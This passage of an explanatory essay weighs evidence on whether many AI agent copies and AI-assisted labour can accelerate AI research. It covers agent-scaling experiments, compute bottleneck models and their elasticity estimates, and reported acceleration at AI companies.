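In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) accepts that many agents can solve many problems faster, but argues that they do much less to help AI solve harder problems. He writes that gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless agents become much better at dividing those problems into parts.

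This is compatible with Ord's result. Ten agents may do as much as one agent that thinks for several times as long, but the extra thinking may only slightly widen the range of problems a model can solve.

Naam compares the gains seen in experiments with those assumed in models of an intelligence explosion, first for 100 agents and then for a billion. His unit for each curve is the gain from one agent to ten. The gap at a billion agents is orders of magnitude wide, but its size depends heavily on the shape of the curve beyond the range of the experiments. Suppose one curve follows N^λ with λ = 0.5, while on another each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount. At 100 agents, the first has gained about 4 units and the second 2. At a billion, the first has gained about 14,600 units and the second 9. The ratio between them has grown from about 2, a difference experiments could measure,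 to about 1,600. The actual curve could steepen or flatten anywhere in the ten-million-fold range between 100 agents and a billion.

The two curves also measure different things. The share of test problems solved can't go above 100 percent, while N^λ has no upper limit. In the growth models, N^λ describes how much research gets done, which is closer to what Naam calls speed. His argument therefore weakens forecasts most if AI progress depends on breakthroughs that no single copy could make, and much less if progress comes mainly from a long series of improvements that one copy could find, given time. Naam says there is less experimental data than he would like and he will revise his view as more arrives.

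*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against him. It compared agents working alone with agents that had no set roles but shared their findings through a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, k communicating agents solved as many tasks as 4k independent ones, and the advantage grew with k. Groups could also reliably solve a task that no single agent could.

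The same happened on a task closer to AI research, writing the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits. Four communicating agents produced a 1,957-byte program with 99.4 percent accuracy. The best program from four independent agents was 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461. So communication can add ability as well as speed. But Park and colleagues found that independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress, and frontier research often has both problems. On ARC-AGI-3, the groups solved at most about 8 percent of the tasks, though they used Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer a leading model.

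### Returns to agent spending on NanoGPT

In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used the NanoGPT speedrun to compare the returns to spending on humans and on agents. It proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. An agent achieves more than a human below that budget and less above it.

To estimate what human improvements cost, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent improvement. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then did six long agent runs, starting from a record set in March 2026. After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents had expenditure horizons of between zero and $3,000. At the human rate, $3,000 buys about a 1.2 percent improvement.

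The older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no real improvement, and their apparent gains came from random variation between training runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements, though the speedrun's maintainer judged only about 70 percent of the best models' contributions good enough to accept.

Even if an agent beats a human on a $1,000 budget, running it twice might not give twice the gain. METR explains why by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent that can reach only some of the apples picks those quickly and cheaply, leaving none for a second run. A person who can reach higher branches works more slowly but keeps making progress. Copies of one model are limited to the same improvements, so adding copies would exhaust those sooner without producing the harder ones.

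However, METR measured spending and did not vary the number of copies. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its agents ran them inefficiently. A better set-up would cut the cost, but METR doubts it would raise the largest improvement the agents could find. The study also leaves out teams of people and agents, which may do better than either alone. Models released since July may also find improvements that these agents could not.

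### The Navier–Stokes swarm

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. They proved that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. In these equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Verifying the proof by computer took another 17 hours.

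OpenAI took several steps to counter the tendency of copies to think alike. It gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, with some seeking a proof and others a disproof, and encouraged them to try a variety of approaches. Later it used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. An organisation of 10,000 people could hardly share partial results so quickly.

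Developers could go further and train copies to differ. Azhar and Warren favour a proposal from the AI company Thinking Machines to develop many AIs in different places, with different values and purposes. In the pooling formula, when c is 0.1, no number of copies can be worth more than 10 independent judges. Lowering c to 0.01 raises that limit to 100. The gain would be smaller if training the models to differ also made some of them worse.

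The proof is strong evidence against any claim that groups of agents can't solve the hardest problems. But mathematics suits them unusually well, because a computer can check a finished proof and one success among thousands of attempts is enough. It is also hard to tell how much the number of agents contributed. OpenAI used a new model much more capable than its public ones, and switched to a further trained version during the work. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours, and OpenAI gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI reports no attempt on Navier–Stokes with a smaller group.

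Measuring what the extra agents contributed would require runs with, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, all using the same model, prompts and earlier results. Giving every group 88 hours would show what extra agents achieve by a deadline. Giving every group the same total number of tokens would show whether many agents can do something that fewer agents cannot do by working longer. At the same rate of work, 100 agents would need about a year to use as many tokens as 10,000 use in 88 hours. If the 100 agents also found the proof, the other 9,900 would have added only speed. Another run, with 10,000 agents unable to communicate, would separate the value of sharing ideas from the value of making more attempts. Each comparison would need several problems and repeated runs, because a single success could be luck.

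## Limited computing power for experiments

An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, point out that the training run that produces a released model is only the last step of a long search. Before it, companies use computing power to run experiments at various scales (experiment compute), generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. A million AI copies could write a million experiments in an afternoon, but the available chips would still limit how many they could run.

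The copies also use chips that could have run experiments. The illustrative cluster with 520,000 copies left no chips for experiments. Suppose research output is proportional to the copies' share of the chips raised to the power 0.55, times the experiments' share raised to the power 0.45. The best split then gives 55 percent of the chips to copies, enough to run 286,000. A developer who gave copies 90 percent of the chips would run 64 percent more copies than under the best split but get about a third less research done.

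### How far labour can replace experiments

Economists have a standard formula for output that depends on two inputs:

Y = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labour and K is experiment compute, each measured relative to today's level. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If chips become 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of chips to researchers by about σ percent.

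When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and a shortage of either input limits output. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so Y can never rise above (1 − a)^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so unlimited labour would make progress at most 32 times faster.

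At ρ = 0, σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = L^a × K^(1 − a), and the ceiling disappears. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a version with a = 0.55 from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. With this version, a million times as much labour makes progress about 2,000 times faster.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with 1,000,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
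|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 (with a = 0.55) | 1 | 45 | 2,000 | None |

The labour in this table is what remains after any parallelization penalty. If the number of researchers rises a million-fold and λ is 0.7, the last row's 2,000 falls to about 200, and the 24 at ρ = −0.2 falls to about 16.

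Small changes in ρ therefore matter a great deal, and nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. Epoch AI used an estimate from US manufacturing, where σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. It argued that a value this low would end a software intelligence explosion before software became ten times more efficient.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research directly. They used 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each one, they compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of renting chips.

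As computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, the companies bought so much more of it that it took up a larger share of their spending. Buyers respond this way when they can easily substitute one input for another, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, AI labour could replace scarce chips fairly easily.

But frontier models were growing too, and researchers may have learned little about the models of 2024 from a test that was large enough in 2016. Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore counts near-frontier experiments, measured as research compute divided by training compute. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, because the models grew faster than chips got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when something they need gets more expensive. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10.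 The economic model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they get extra experiments.

The data are too weak to show which of the two answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption weakens the second version most, because it holds the number of frontier experiments constant for the whole decade. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have left σ roughly unchanged. Instead, σ fell from 2.58 to about zero.

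The conditions for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips also depend on which version is right. If σ is above 1, the returns to research, r, must exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's exponent must exceed 1, so an exponent of 0.55 raises the threshold for r to about 1.8. Only one of Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates of r is that high, the 1.9 for language models. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

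### Ideas that pay off only at large scale

The two versions differ on whether researchers need experiments close to frontier size. If tests at a thousandth of that scale are just as informative, the same chips can run a thousand times as many.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a reason to doubt that small tests are enough. Much of the measured gain in training efficiency may come from a handful of innovations that help more as training runs get larger. Suppose a new method saves 1 percent of the computing power in a small test and 30 percent in a frontier run. Random variation between runs would hide the 1 percent saving, and researchers who could run only small tests would drop the method. Extra researchers would help only if they could predict how the gain grows with scale. Epoch AI warns that all estimates of these efficiency gains are very uncertain, and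 that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change them by close to a factor of ten.

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, replies that the argument doesn't fit the past ten years. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over that period, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did.

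Scale-dependent innovations are another possible explanation for that history. If old ideas become more valuable in larger runs, measured software efficiency can keep rising while researchers test fewer new ideas at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues also note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute. With a fixed stock of chips, the runs would stop growing and this source of progress would run out.

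### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

Davidson accepts that ρ may be negative but thinks the economic estimates exaggerate the limit. He reports estimates from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. These estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the figure of 2,000 at σ = 1, which assumes that an exponent stays constant over a million-fold range.

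He also argues that people need time to reorganise work around a new mix of inputs. A factory that suddenly gets many more workers can't use them well with its existing machines, but over the years it can find processes that make good use of them, so long-run estimates of ρ are closer to zero. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

The economic data also cover only increases in the number of workers, not in their ability or speed. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, rather than its median one. Their median estimate was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they concern the kind of improvement a better model would bring.

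He also objects to the treatment of K, since researchers need chips only to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the formula, doubling both L and K doubles Y whatever the value of ρ. So if better software raised both inputs equally, the ceiling would rise along with the labour, and the condition for acceleration would return to r above 1. This argument holds only for experiments at a fixed level of ability. If the useful experiments are those near the frontier, better algorithms make test runs and frontier runs equally more efficient, so the ratio between them stays the same.

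Davidson adds that AI can improve by several routes, including better scaffolding (the software around a model), and a shortage of compute stops progress only if it blocks all of them. He finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He bases this judgment on his own thinking and conversations with AI researchers. Within his range, he says, compute makes little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. But in the table, after labour has grown by only three orders of magnitude, progress is about three times slower at ρ = −0.2 than at ρ = 0 with equal weights.

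He gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that, without more hardware, software progress would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year.

### The slow corporation

Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland imagine a "slow corporation" with too little labour. Suppose, for example, that it has one week for research instead of a year, but 52 times as many chips. It can do as much computing in that week as an ordinary company does in a year, but its staff have about a fiftieth of the time to think. If experiment compute were all that mattered, the company would make a year's progress in its week, but most people would expect far less. Greenblatt argues that if losing that much labour would badly slow research, we should expect a similarly large increase to speed it up a lot.

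The formula shows how someone could accept the first half of this argument and reject the second. At ρ = −0.2 with equal weights, cutting labour fiftyfold reduces output to about a tenth, and raising it fiftyfold increases output about five times. At ρ = −1, the cut reduces output to a twenty-fifth, while the increase only doubles it. Such lopsided results would be unsurprising, because a company divides its budget between staff and chips so that neither is badly short, and from a balanced position a large cut to one input hurts more than a large increase helps. The thought experiment is a good argument against the view that labour hardly matters today, but it doesn't rule out a low limit on the gains from adding more.

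### Choosing better experiments

Researchers can also get more from the same chips by choosing better experiments, stopping failing ones early and interpreting results more carefully. On TasteVal, a benchmark of research taste, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with 2.3 times less experiment compute.

If that advantage carried over to a whole company, it would be like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. Under Greenblatt's version of the formula, research would go about 1.5 times faster (2.3^0.45). At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling would rise from 32 to about 74 times today's pace. The advantage may be smaller in research where the problem isn't set in advance. But it has been growing quickly, and it is the best measured evidence that AI can loosen the compute limit.

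This gain comes from better researchers rather than more of them, so a company could get it with a single copy choosing the experiments. A million copies whose taste only matched the experts' would waste as much compute on each experiment as the experts do, yet counting copies would make them seem far better than the single copy.

### Diverging results at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

By late 2026, leading companies were using enough AI labour to measure its effect on overall progress. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more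 computing power and organisational investment. But in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a much larger effect. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

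The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

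METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding that matters most for experiment compute. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

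A simpler possible explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic got a one-time gain from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably mattered in late 2025, but thinks that AI assistance explains most of the acceleration now.

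If METR is right, researchers' own work must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). A model's capability depends on training compute as well as software, so doubling overall progress through software alone requires software to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must then rise by a factor of four to nine, the square of the software speedup. She suggests that the uplift is now about tenfold, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

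Cotra adds that this would be like giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes outside, rather than a team of ten, and that Anthropic probably could not have matched it by hiring any number of people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines uplift the same way, as doing everything faster, including meetings and thinking. When Greenblatt wrote it, he thought even a fourfold uplift was very unlikely.

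Tadepalli objects that Cotra and METR leave out growth in research compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but experiments use a separate compute budget. If AI doubles what researchers can do, their company has a strong incentive to double the compute for testing their ideas. With exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, progress then doubles, and AI accounts for 55 percent of the gain. Applying this split to the 80 percent of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI gives 44 percent to AI and 36 percent to research compute.

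The calculation depends on how easily Anthropic could get more compute, since it would have to buy chips or take them from training and from customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that he checked this assumption and found that AI's share of the combined effect would reach 80 percent only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. One Anthropic researcher told METR that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute still were.

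However, Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from what a sensible company would do, and one piece of evidence counts against that inference. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times. If research compute had grown in proportion, software progress would be 12 times faster by his formula, far more than METR found. Either the staff overestimate their uplift or research compute grew by much less.

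We cannot tell from a doubling of progress whether there is a ceiling. To make software improve two to three times faster without extra compute, labour would have to rise about 3.5 to 7 times at σ = 1 with an exponent of 0.55, or about 4.5 to 12 times at ρ = −0.2 with equal weights. Those ranges overlap, and nobody can measure the uplift precisely enough to tell them apart. For a software intelligence explosion, in which the supply of chips is fixed, it matters more whether extra compute contributed to the doubling. If Anthropic doubled its progress by doubling both labour and research compute, doubling labour alone would have made progress only about 1.5 times faster.
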